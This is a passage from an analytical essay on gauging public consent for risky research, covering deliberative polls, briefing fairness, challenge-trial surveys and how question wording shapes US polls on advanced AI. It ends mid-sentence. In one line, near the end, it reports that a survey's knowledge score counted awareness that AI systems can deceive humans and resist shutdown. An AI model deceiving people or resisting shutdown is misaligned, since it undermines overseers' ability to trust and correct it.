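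Fishkin invented the deliberative poll and holds the trademark on its name, so he is not a neutral judge of its rivals. But the point about numbers is arithmetic. He also accepts that juries do fairly well on questions of fact. A science court might therefore be most useful for establishing where experts agree and differ, so that a larger sample could read its findings before being polled.

### What short briefings changed

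In 2017, MacIntyre and colleagues surveyed 274 Australians and 278 Americans through an online panel with quotas for age, gender and other traits. They excluded medical researchers and law enforcement professionals. Participants answered a set of questions, read background information and case studies on dual-use research and biosecurity in stages, and then answered the same questions again. The example in the questions about acceptability was the engineering of influenza viruses.

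| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The research is unacceptable | 28% | 44% |
| High or very high risk of a laboratory accident | 29% | 42% |
| High or very high risk of bioterrorism | 34% | 44% |
| Not confident that engineered viruses are stored securely | 35% | 52% |
| Engineered organisms might threaten my health | 49% | 55% |

Two-thirds of respondents gave the same answer on acceptability both times. Of the 109 who came to find the research unacceptable, 73 had been unsure and 36 had accepted it. More than a third of those who accepted the research at the start no longer did at the end, while only 13 percent of those who first rejected it changed their answer. The published counts imply that acceptance fell from 36 percent to between 26 and 30 percent.

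Because no comparison group answered the questions twice without reading anything, the survey can't establish whether the information itself lowered support for the research. Some people may have changed their answers merely because thinking about accidents for several minutes made accidents seem likelier. The content of the briefing matters too. MacIntyre and colleagues describe it as factual and non-partisan, and they tried to avoid bias in how they framed the survey, but they also argue in the same article that the benefits of such research are unproven and that policymakers should consider alternatives. Case studies in biosecurity are mostly about things going wrong, since there is little to write about when research proceeds safely.

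In a human challenge trial, scientists deliberately infect healthy volunteers to study a disease or test a vaccine. For *Public attitudes to a human challenge study with SARS-CoV-2*, Barker, Collet and colleagues (2022) surveyed 2,441 British adults in October 2020 about doing this with the coronavirus. The polling company YouGov supplied 2,137 respondents from its panel, and the researchers recruited the other 304 through social media and their own networks. Before the survey, 78 percent had heard nothing about the idea. Everyone watched a short animation explaining it, then said whether such a study should take place in Britain. They answered the same question again after about 20 minutes of other questions, and this time 69 percent agreed that it should, including 28 percent who agreed strongly.

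People gave their first answer after watching the animation, so the survey cannot show how the animation affected their opinions. Comparing their two answers shows, at most, the effect of thinking about the arguments in the questionnaire. The timing probably affected the answers too. Britain was entering its second wave of Covid-19, no vaccine had been approved there, and little was known about long Covid. Some people also mistakenly believed that deliberate infection was a normal step in testing vaccines.

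Only 33 percent were willing to be infected themselves. This may be consistent with supporting the trials, since someone can think a risk is too high for them and still want to let willing adults take it. But it makes support for challenge trials weak evidence about support for most high-stakes research, because the people at greatest risk in a challenge trial have each consented, while people near a virus laboratory have not.

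The consultation had some influence on the study. It began in April 2020, about ten months before the study was approved, with 57 younger adults in discussion groups. Barker and colleagues report that they responded positively overall but had concerns and questions that called for more information. *Consulting and involving the public in the first human COVID-19 human challenge* (Smith, 2022) reports that the ethics committee received early findings. After discussions with people from ethnic minorities, who appeared to face a higher risk from the disease, the team decided not to exclude them and used a tool to assess each volunteer's risk. Members of the public also got the team to add comparisons and pictures to the volunteers' information sheets. When vaccines arrived and a new variant spread, the team held another discussion to check whether the study was still justified, which most consultations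 don't do after the facts have changed. Those in the discussion continued to support the study.

Support was lower in Singapore, though the question was also different. In *An Ethical Analysis of Public Attitudes towards Controlled Human Infection Studies*, 49 percent of 612 respondents agreed that the benefits of a coronavirus challenge study outweighed the risks, 18 percent disagreed and 33 percent were neutral. But 78 percent thought such studies could save many lives, so a poll that asked only about the benefit would have made support look almost 30 points higher.

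David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and colleagues (2021) surveyed 5,920 people in Australia, Britain, Canada, Hong Kong, New Zealand, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. Respondents read how a standard vaccine trial differs from two faster designs, a challenge trial and a design that combines an early test of safety and immune response with the large trial that shows whether the vaccine works. Seventy-five percent preferred a challenge trial to the standard design, and 63 percent preferred the combined design to the standard one. The researchers also tested comprehension and found that most respondents understood the main differences and ethical trade-offs. Their answers are therefore much less likely to be non-attitudes, although people can understand a text and still not know what it left out.

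The World Health Organization had worried that the public would find such trials unethical. According to eGlobal Travel Media, Broockman and colleagues concluded that their findings "bolster the case for these accelerated designs". Elsey, Manheim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Ethical acceptability of human challenge trials* that earlier surveys found support for Covid-19 challenge trials but seldom asked about challenge trials in principle. The surveys for emergency medical trials found a wide gap between support for a particular trial and support for such trials in principle.

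In three of these studies, respondents ended up with a view that someone on the research team already held. MacIntyre's team doubted the benefits of dual-use research, and its respondents turned against it. Nir Eyal, one of Broockman's co-authors, had publicly argued for coronavirus challenge trials early in the pandemic, and Christopher Chiu, one of Barker's co-authors, led the British one. Both surveys found clear support. This doesn't show that anyone slanted a briefing, since people who study a subject closely form views about it, and the public might reach the same views for the same good reasons. But a survey that uses only one briefing can't show whether respondents were persuaded by good reasons or by a one-sided text.

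### Audiences that choose themselves

On 11 March 2026 about 180 people came to a public lecture at Harvard on whether advanced AI could cause human extinction. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then led a conversation of about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

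Survey respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, choosing from seven ranges. The median answer rose from the range around 50 percent to the range around 70 percent, while the mean rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Fifty-four people did not change their answer, 29 went up and 6 went down. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 went up and nobody went down. Two of the 10 self-described experts went down, and the other 8 kept their answers. People also became more confident in their answers, especially those new to the subject.

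These results cannot show what the public thinks about the risk, or how far the same talk would change the public's views. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and even beforehand, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70 percent agreed with the same sentence. Even the newcomers were interested enough to come, and only one person in the sample had heard nothing at all about the subject. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection, and also that people may feel pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard. The event does show that an hour of argument can change some people's estimates, so the choice of speaker matters in a consent poll.

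Britain had the same problem on a national scale. In 2003 the government sponsored *GM Nation?*, a public debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. Anyone could attend one of several hundred local meetings or send in a feedback form, and more than 36,000 people sent one. More than half of the forms rejected GM crops in Britain under any circumstances. Nick Pidgeon, Wouter Poortinga and colleagues (2005) compared the debate with a survey of 1,363 people that they had commissioned in 2003. In the survey, 36 percent opposed GM food, 13 percent supported it and 39 percent did neither. The questions were not identical, but the people who sent in forms were clearly far more hostile to GM than the public, which was mostly cautious or undecided.

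A larger debate would not have helped. If people with strong opinions are ten times as likely to send in a form, they will dominate whether 3,000 people reply or 300,000. In the United States, Barack Obama's transition team let people submit and rank policy ideas online during two wars and an economic crisis. According to Fishkin, the top priorities were legalising marijuana and online gambling. Random sampling prevents campaigners from flooding a consultation, because people cannot volunteer to be in the sample.

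The organisers of *GM Nation?* knew that volunteers might not be typical of the public, so they also recruited 77 other people, who met in ten small groups, spent two weeks learning more about GM and then met again. These people started out less hostile than the volunteers, but they became more worried about the risks as they learned more, though they also saw more merit in some uses. The volunteers' feedback forms were therefore a poor measure of public opinion in 2003. They may have shown which way opinion would move as people learned more, but 77 people are too few to show how far it would move.

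### How a deliberative poll works

George Gallup, a founder of modern polling, hoped to combine a representative sample with real discussion. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) quote his 1939 claim that newspapers, radio and opinion polls had together created a town meeting on a national scale. But most people have little reason to study a policy on which they have one vote among millions. A deliberative poll gives each participant one vote among a few hundred and one voice in a group of about fifteen, which makes studying the policy more worthwhile.

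Between the two surveys, participants typically spend a weekend together, and several safeguards are meant to keep the result fair. Organisers pay participants a fee and cover their travel and lodging so that poorer or busier people can come. An advisory board whose members hold opposing views checks the briefing materials beforehand. Organisers assign participants to groups at random, and trained moderators stop anyone from dominating and do not press for agreement. Experts who disagree with one another answer the groups' questions, and participants complete the final questionnaire confidentially.

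People can turn down the invitation, which weakens the random selection. Organisers therefore compare the opinions, age and income of those who came with those of people who only completed the first survey. Fishkin also recommends a control group that answers both questionnaires without deliberating, because news between the two may have changed opinions. He says that more than two-thirds of the opinion questions across all deliberative polls have shown statistically significant changes.

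In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberation on AI, which it describes in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered proposals in a Colorado law on algorithms that make or influence decisions about consumers. The lab compared both groups with control groups. If three in ten participants switch sides on a proposal, the smallest net change that can be reliably detected is about 7.5 percentage points with 202 participants and about 15 with 52. The topic was also much easier than superintelligence, because people can picture an algorithm refusing them a loan and experts do not dispute that this happens.

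Two polls on nuclear power are closer to high-stakes research, because their participants had to weigh the chance of a disaster. Japan held one in 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident. Among its 285 participants, support for giving up nuclear power entirely rose from 33 to 47 percent. South Korea held one in 2017 on whether to finish two partly built reactors, Shin Gori 5 and 6. In the first survey, 37 percent wanted to finish them, 28 percent wanted to stop and 36 percent were undecided. After deliberation, 471 participants voted 59.5 to 40.5 percent to finish them. The two governments asked different questions at different times, so the results do not contradict each other, but they are evidence that deliberation does not always make people more cautious or always persuade them to support a technology that experts favor.

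### The comparison with a patient's consent

Fishkin compares this process to informed consent in medicine. Patients, he writes, "should know what they are agreeing to", and he thinks something similar applies to a whole people. The philosopher Arnon Keren criticizes this comparison in *Science and Informed, Counterfactual, Democratic Consent*, beginning with patients who cannot decide for themselves. Doctors are supposed to choose what such a patient would have chosen, even if another choice would be better for the patient's health. If an unconscious Jehovah's Witness would have refused a blood transfusion, the doctors should not give one. A public that knows nothing about virology seems to be in a similar position, and a deliberative poll seems to reveal what that public would have chosen.

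Keren argues that a government following the informed majority differs in two important ways from a doctor following a patient's values. The doctor may put a patient's values ahead of that same patient's health, whereas the government may sacrifice some people's interests to other people's values. People also have a right to make decisions about their own lives that does not extend to the lives of others.

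The other difference is that doctors infer the patient's choice from values the patient held. Participants in a deliberative poll form new opinions in conditions the rest of the public has never experienced, so nobody can assume that these opinions express the public's existing commitments. A majority decision may not even follow from principles that the majority accepts. In this example, three citizens judge an experiment.

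| | Could it prevent a pandemic? | If it could, would the risk be worth it? | Should it go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Citizen B | Yes | No | No |
| Citizen C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each citizen is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion. Whether the public approves then depends on whether the organisers ask about the conclusion or the premises.

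Keren's objection is strongest against treating a deliberative poll as consent. That people would have agreed to something does not mean they did, as Wong's discussion of hypothetical consent also suggests. Fishkin concedes that the result is "almost inevitably" counterfactual, since the public will rarely study any issue as closely as his participants do. He claims only that it has a "recommending force", meaning that other people ought to take it seriously. A recommendation from well-informed fellow citizens is useful, but people who reject it have not consented.

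A weekend of study may lead 500 people to approve of an experiment, but it doesn't change the opinions of the millions who did not attend. An ordinary poll is therefore the better guide to whether the public will protest. A government that also needs to know how people weigh the benefits and risks once they understand them has to run a deliberative poll as well.

Comparing the results can be useful in itself, and Keren proposes this as the proper role of deliberative polls. Scientists and the public differ in both knowledge and interests, and when they disagree it is hard to tell which difference is responsible. A deliberative sample can help, but only if the briefing was fair, because its members have the public's interests and something closer to the scientists' knowledge. If they come to agree with the scientists, the public's objections may have been due to ignorance. If they learn the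 facts and still side with the public, the scientists should consider whether they have different interests or have lost people's trust.

### Who writes the briefing, and how to check it

Researchers who want to run an experiment know the most about it, but they also have the strongest reason to make it sound safe. Committed opponents have a reason to make it sound dangerous. Even a writer with no stake must choose which true statements to include. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. A briefing could accurately tell people that the typical expert puts the danger at one in twenty, or that experts on average put it at about one in six. When experts disagree this much, readers need to see how widely the estimates vary.

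Fishkin's solution is an advisory board of people with opposing views, who must all have a chance to challenge the briefing. For a virus experiment, the board might include a virologist who does such work, a biosafety specialist who wants it stopped and a resident of the laboratory's town. Such a briefing might resemble the one that Saul Perlmutter's team at Berkeley wrote for a class exercise on gene drives, which gives arguments on both sides. Mosquitoes kill more than 700,000 people a year by some estimates, and gene drives could be a cheap way to fight the diseases these insects spread. But wiping out a species could deprive other animals of food, and modified insects would cross borders.

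A sponsor that appoints the board could fill the critics' seats with mild critics. Letting well-known opponents choose their own representatives would make this harder, as would publishing any objection the board could not resolve. A balanced briefing doesn't have to give every claim equal space. A briefing on the MMR vaccine that spent half its length on the claim that the vaccine causes autism would mislead people more than one that explained why doctors reject that claim.

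Members of the public can find faults that experts miss. Before the British challenge trial survey, Barker and colleagues showed the animation and a draft questionnaire to 28 people and revised both after hearing their comments. This is a good test of clarity but a weaker test of fairness, because people new to a subject cannot notice what the materials leave out.

The organisers could test the briefing more directly with an experiment that randomly divides 1,500 respondents into three groups of 500. One group would read a text by the project's supporters, another a text by its critics, and the third the board's joint version. If approval were 66 percent in the first group and 45 percent in the second, the 21-point gap would far exceed the margin of error of about six points for such a comparison. Approval would then depend heavily on who wrote the briefing, and the organisers would have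 little reason to treat the joint version's figure as the public's settled view. If approval were 61 and 58 percent, they could be more confident that it did not depend on the author. They could also add a fourth group with no briefing to measure how much reading any briefing changed approval. The experiment would cost little compared with a deliberative poll.

Organisers should also ask a few factual questions after the briefing, as Broockman and colleagues did, to check whether people understood it. When someone answers wrongly, explaining the point again in different words is fairer than dropping them from the sample. People with less education would probably fail more often, so dropping everyone who fails could bias the result. In the survey by MacIntyre and colleagues, less educated respondents rated the risks of accidents and bioterrorism higher after the briefing than others did. Removing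 them would have made the sample look less worried about a laboratory leak, though they would be just as exposed to one.

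## Wording the question: lessons from polls on advanced AI

Even among people who have read the same fair briefing, the wording of a question may change the answers. Polls on AI show how large this effect can be, because many organisations with different aims have recently asked Americans about the same technology. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions and warns that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question, whom they sample and when they ask.

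### Worry, pace, rules, bans and projects

A person can worry about AI without wanting it to slow down. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want stricter rules but oppose a ban, and someone who opposes a ban may still object to a particular company training a particular system next year. Poll answers come close to consent only when the question describes a specific project and its risks and safeguards, much as patients consent to a particular operation rather than to surgery in general.

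In March 2026, the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 57 percent of respondents thought AI was advancing too fast, but only 41 percent were pessimistic about its future development and 44 percent were optimistic. If the same people answered both questions, at least 16 percent thought AI was advancing too fast without being pessimistic about its future development.

The table below compares six US polls. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI, published one in October 2025 and summarised it in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Three days after publishing the poll, FLI released the Statement on Superintelligence, which demands "strong public buy-in", so it had a stake in the result. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes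 a later survey of voters by the same pollster, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette. The other polls are from CBS News (*Will AI harm humans?*), Quinnipiac University Poll (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), ABC News (*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026), and the Associated Press with the research organisation NORC (reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow, 2026).

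| Poll | Date | Sample | What respondents judged | Result | Attitude measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | 29 Sept to 5 Oct 2025 | 2,000 adults | How companies should develop superhuman AI, if at all | 64% never, or not until it is safe and controllable | Support for a ban, often conditional |
| CBS News | Published 18 Sept 2026 | Adults | What should happen to AI development | Slow it, but do not stop it | Pace |
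| Quinnipiac | Published 30 Sept 2026 | Adults | Their concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Worry |
| AP-NORC | 24 to 28 Sept 2026 | 2,140 adults | Whether AI in the US is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly | Pace |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | Published 21 Oct 2026 | Adults | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% bad, 42% good | Overall verdict |
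| Bryson Gillette | Late Sept 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% opposed | View of a type of project |

None of these pollsters asked about a particular project. Bryson Gillette's 2026 survey comes closest because it defined superintelligent AI and told respondents who would build it, but it did not describe a specific system or its safeguards. The survey is still a reason for companies not to assume that the public would agree to such a project.

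Quinnipiac's 73 percent is hard to interpret. When YouGov asked a similar question in 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research group, pointed out that "concerned" could mean that respondents thought extinction was likely, thought it would be terrible if it happened, or felt anxious about it. In October 2026, only 33 percent told ABC's pollsters that AI poses a high risk of human extinction. Quinnipiac also found that 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents doing so by themselves. Someone who fears misuse might accept a project with tight security that someone who fears loss of control would reject.

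Answers also depend on the time limit in the question. In 2023, YouGov asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without giving a time limit, and 44 percent of respondents said very or somewhat likely. When Rethink Priorities asked about the next ten years, 9 percent thought extinction at least moderately likely, and 22 percent did for the next 50 years.

### How the alternatives change support for a ban

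*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, provides the best evidence that answer options matter. The institute, which publishes polls on the risks of advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and made them choose between pairs of policies.

| Choice | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% | No regulation, 8% |
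| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on systems more powerful than today's | Standards, 66% | Ban, 21% |
| A ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% | No regulation, 17% |

Support for a ban was either 21 or 63 percent, depending on the alternative. The institute calls the ban "outright" in one comparison and "temporary" in the other, which may explain part of the gap. Its questions on local data centres avoid this problem because the wording of the ban stayed the same. In those questions, 57 percent wanted a ban when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, compared with 38 percent when the alternative had mandatory safeguards.

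These voters' answers were consistent, since a person can prefer standards to a ban and a ban to doing nothing. But if a pollster asks only whether to allow a project, respondents have to guess what will happen if they say no. Some may expect the company to wait for better safeguards, while others may expect a rival to build the same system without any safeguards, so they are answering different questions.

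ABC's pollsters gave people no middle choice. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, respondents could call AI's current impact on society mixed, and a majority did, while 35 percent called it negative and 10 percent positive. If the people in both surveys held similar views, removing the middle choice would have added 22 points to the negative side and 32 to the positive side. This would have made more people appear negative about AI, but it would also have made the public look more evenly divided, because the gap between the two sides shrank from 25 points to 15.

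Analysts can also drop the middle group after the interviews. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, a June 2026 survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9 percent were more excited and 37 percent were equally both. An analyst who left out the 37 percent could report that 85 percent of those who took a side were more concerned.

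Offering a "not sure" option has a smaller effect on the overall picture. AP-NORC found that 64 percent of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Blue Rose let people say they were not sure, and 15 percent did. Leaving them out raises its "too fast" figure from 57 to 67 percent, close to AP-NORC's. For a consent poll, the lower figure, which includes the unsure respondents, would be the right one to report, as it was for the emergency trials.

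### "Until proven safe"

In the AI Policy Institute poll, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show it is controllable. In FLI's survey, 64 percent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. But when Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30 percent wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The polls ran at different times and used different wording, but many people who would agree to a pause when it is the only proposal would probably choose something milder if it were offered.

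The phrase "until proven safe" also groups together people who disagree. The 64 percent in FLI's main result on superhuman AI includes 30 percent who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34 percent who would accept it if it were proven safe. Some of the second group may expect that proof within a year, while others may think it impossible, and they may disagree about whether a company's own tests would count. The condition also makes refusal easy, since nobody has to give up the benefits for good. A company could present the same opinion as support by asking whether people would welcome superhuman AI once scientists had proved it safe.

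FLI's survey shows another weakness of asking about one policy at a time. Seventy-three percent of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 percent supported an immediate pause, so at least 37 percent supported both. These respondents may have wanted a pause followed by regulated development, but their answers don't show which policy they would choose if they could have only one.

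Some poll questions ask about two policies at once. According to Common Dreams, the firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters in September 2026 about a bill that would temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently prohibit superintelligence. Sixty-eight percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it. Someone who wanted the pause but not the permanent ban had to accept or reject both.

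### Reasons and reminders inside a questionnaire

Pollsters often attach a reason to each answer. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which about eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach that would manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Someone who wanted rapid progress for medical reasons had no suitable answer to choose.

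Fox did not ask any voters a version of the question without China, so it is hard to say how much mentioning China changed the result. Caution still won easily. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half thought competing with China was highly important for government policy, while about eight in ten thought the same of human control of AI.

Other questions lead respondents more openly. Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), published by the advocacy group Demand Progress, asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways, such as blackmail or the development of nuclear and biological weapons. Sixty-three percent said yes, 17 percent said no and 20 percent were unsure. Because the question asks only whether AI "could" be used in dangerous ways, a no is hard to defend, and the examples encourage a yes.

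Earlier questions in a poll can influence how people answer later ones. In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley found that 37 percent of Americans would let Communist reporters work in the United States. When interviewers first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, the figure rose to 73 percent, presumably because people wanted to be consistent.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report on FLI's survey, shows the long description of superhuman AI that respondents read. It said that such AI could outmanoeuvre human organisations and that many researchers thought it might follow expert-level AI within months or weeks. It mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". Respondents also rated six possible benefits and six risks, including extinction, as reasons for or against development. If the questionnaire followed the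 order of the report, they did this before giving their overall position. The lists were roughly balanced, so it is unclear which way they pushed people, but these respondents had spent much longer thinking about extinction than most of the public.

The risk questions may also have confused some people. Between 22 and 24 percent of respondents rated each risk of superhuman AI, including extinction, a bad reason not to develop it. Such similar figures for very different dangers suggest that some respondents misread the double negative, although others may have thought the dangers too unlikely to matter.

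Many people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. They found that 45 percent agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35 percent agreed that it would make life worse. If people had treated the statements as opposites, about 45 percent would have disagreed that AI would make life worse, but only 35 percent disagreed. This tendency may be why the AI Policy Institute's three agree-or-disagree statements on controlling AI drew 82 to 86 percent support, more than any of its eight questions on federal oversight.

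Researchers can partly correct for people's tendency to agree with survey statements by including a reversed statement. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), for example, asks about both supporting and opposing regulation that slows AI, then flips the scores for the opposing statement before averaging the two. Someone who agrees with everything then ends up near the middle.

A broad term can change the subject of a question. Eom and colleagues found that 61 percent of respondents supported research involving AI, in the same month that FLI reported that 64 percent did not want superhuman AI yet, if ever. Eom's respondents had read a description of AI whose examples included self-driving cars and apps that recommend music, so a company planning to build superintelligence could not honestly cite their support.

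### Testing a wording with a split sample

Comparing polls from different organisations can suggest that wording matters but cannot isolate its effect. In a split-sample experiment, a pollster randomly gives half the respondents one version of a question and the other half another version, changing nothing else. Because chance decides who sees which version, the groups should otherwise be alike, and any difference larger than sampling error is due to the wording. For two halves of equal size and support near 50 percent, the margin of error for the difference is

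margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 / n)

where n is the number of people in each half. To distinguish a three-point effect from chance, a pollster would need more than 2,100 people in each half.

The choice between "allow" and "forbid" can change the results of a poll about bans. In 1940, 62 percent of one sample of Americans said the country should not "allow" public speeches against democracy, but only 46 percent of a comparable sample said it should "forbid" them. Not allowing something has the same result as forbidding it, but forbidding sounds harsher.

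*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a split-sample experiment in which changing a definition had no detectable effect on the answers. The survey asked 1,329 AI researchers how much society should prioritise AI safety research. Some saw an older definition of such research, with examples such as making machine learning easier for humans to interpret, and the others saw a revised one. The average answers differed by only 0.03 standard deviations, well within chance, and the sample was large enough to make a difference of more than about 0.15 unlikely. Overall, 70 percent wanted more priority for safety research. The result is reassuring about those two definitions, but the respondents were specialists who had probably thought about the subject before. Members of the public who make up an answer on the spot have less prior thinking to base it on, so the wording may affect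 them more.

Rethink Priorities' comparison with YouGov shows why randomisation matters. In spring 2023, both asked Americans about an open letter calling for a pause on some AI research. YouGov found 58 to 61 percent in favour across three versions of the question, while Rethink Priorities found 51 percent in favour and 25 percent opposed. Rethink Priorities had tried to word its question more neutrally, telling respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, where one YouGov version had said more than 1,000, and that other leaders disagreed.

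It suggested that the neutral wording might explain the lower support. That is plausible, but one of YouGov's versions also included an opposing view and still found 60 percent in favour. The two organisations also recruited people differently. Rethink Priorities also asked about a federal AI agency similar to the FDA, using wording very similar to that of a Monmouth University poll from a few months earlier. It found 70 percent support, while Monmouth had found 55. If nearly identical questions can produce a 15-point gap, a gap of seven to ten points on the pause could have many causes.

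A consent poll could borrow from the designs of some newer experiments. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants read a packet that described AI in either human or plain terms. Another group read alarming articles about large-scale risks, to check that a single reading session could change people's views. Without such a check, a finding of no effect may only mean that the experiment was too weak. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes an experiment that measured support for an imaginary AI project. Respondents were told to assume that the project's model had conscious experience, and the versions differed in what they said about safeguards. Asking about a project and varying one condition is the right form for a consent poll, though few respondents will ever face the situation described.

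Lundgren and Tallberg asked respondents to compare pairs of AI rules that varied in several features at once, including whether governments or technology firms would write the rules. By averaging over many random combinations, researchers can estimate how much each feature matters to respondents. A pollster could use the same method to estimate how much the safeguards and oversight of a virus experiment matter to the public.

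### "Consent of the governed" without an agreed overseer

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted in March and April 2025 through a panel run by RAND, a research institute. Respondents rated how important it was for "a responsible entity" to oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. Seventy-eight percent chose 6 or more out of 10, and 48 percent chose 10.

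This is strong support for oversight, but the question made it easy to give. Few people would oppose a "responsible" overseer, and respondents could rate everything highly without having to give anything up. In the same survey, 72 percent gave 6 or more to the importance of American leadership in AI, although strict oversight might slow American companies down.

Respondents then chose whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems. The options included the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership and a multinational partnership. People could also say that no oversight was necessary. The most common answer was "none of the above".

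Sargent and colleagues interpret this as having no opinion, and conclude that many Americans have not yet formed preferences about institutions. That may be true of many respondents, since the survey had no separate "don't know" option. But other surveys have found distrust. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and one in five of FLI's respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. Some of RAND's respondents had probably considered every institution on the list and rejected them all. The survey needed separate answers for the two groups, because a government could respond to missing opinions with more information, but would have to change the institutions to address distrust.

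More than half of the people who picked a listed institution chose one of the two partnerships. This result is fairly convincing because they had already answered questions about American leadership and Chinese dominance, which might be expected to push them towards national control. People who were more worried about China were somewhat more likely to choose the US government or private firms, so mentioning China in a consent poll might change whom people want in charge, even if it does not change how cautious they are. However, the question was about who should operate the systems, and someone could want a company to run them and a government agency to inspect them.

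Respondents never said whether anyone should build these systems, although the survey's title suggests a kind of consent. The question about trust presupposed that the systems would be developed. A government could cite the 78 percent as support for oversight, but not as permission to develop them.

### What holds across sponsors

Every poll here that asked about regulation found support for some kind of it, regardless of who paid for the poll. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports one of the lower levels of support, from August 2026.

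| Sponsor | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Independent safety standards, even if AI development slows | 86% | 9% |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| FLI | Slow, heavily regulated development | 73% | 12% |
| Rutgers University | Strict regulation because of risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% | 25% |

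The advocacy groups' figures fall between those of the two universities, so a sponsor's politics do not predict the size of the majority. Rutgers probably found less support because it gave people a reason to choose the other side. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a May 2026 Fox News poll in which nearly eight in ten voters thought regulation urgent. None of these polls came from an AI company, which would have been the hardest test of whether the sponsor affects the result.

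The view that AI is moving too fast is also robust. Respondents chose "too fast" over "too slow" by eight to one in AP-NORC's poll, which used a randomly recruited panel, and by a higher ratio in Blue Rose's. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans in the AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too quickly.

Support for stopping is much less stable, as the results on bans and pauses show, and so are overall judgments of AI. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while a 2026 Bentley University and Gallup poll reported by Semafor found that nearly 40 percent think AI does more harm than good. The effect of age also reverses between polls. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73 percent of people over 65 were more concerned than excited, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. In ABC's poll, people under 30 were the most likely to call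 AI bad for society. Opinion is also changing, so permission from a 2023 poll would be out of date. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2026.

Sponsors can still influence a poll's findings through what they choose to measure. The Future of Life Institute emphasises that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. In its survey, 72 percent of those with high knowledge scores wanted superhuman AI only once it is safe, or never, against 49 percent of those with low scores. But the score measured whether people knew what AI can already do, including deceiving humans and resisting shutdown, so people who had heard about these dangers scored higher. That may partly explain the link. Whether informed people appear more cautious depends on how the pollster decides who is informed. Among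 people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 46 percent supported unrestricted development.

### A weak question and a better one

A company that wanted to claim public consent might ask this:

> Do you agree that responsible companies should be free to develop advanced AI, which could help cure diseases, once it has been proven safe?

Most people would probably say yes, and the answer would be almost worthless. A more useful version would be longer:

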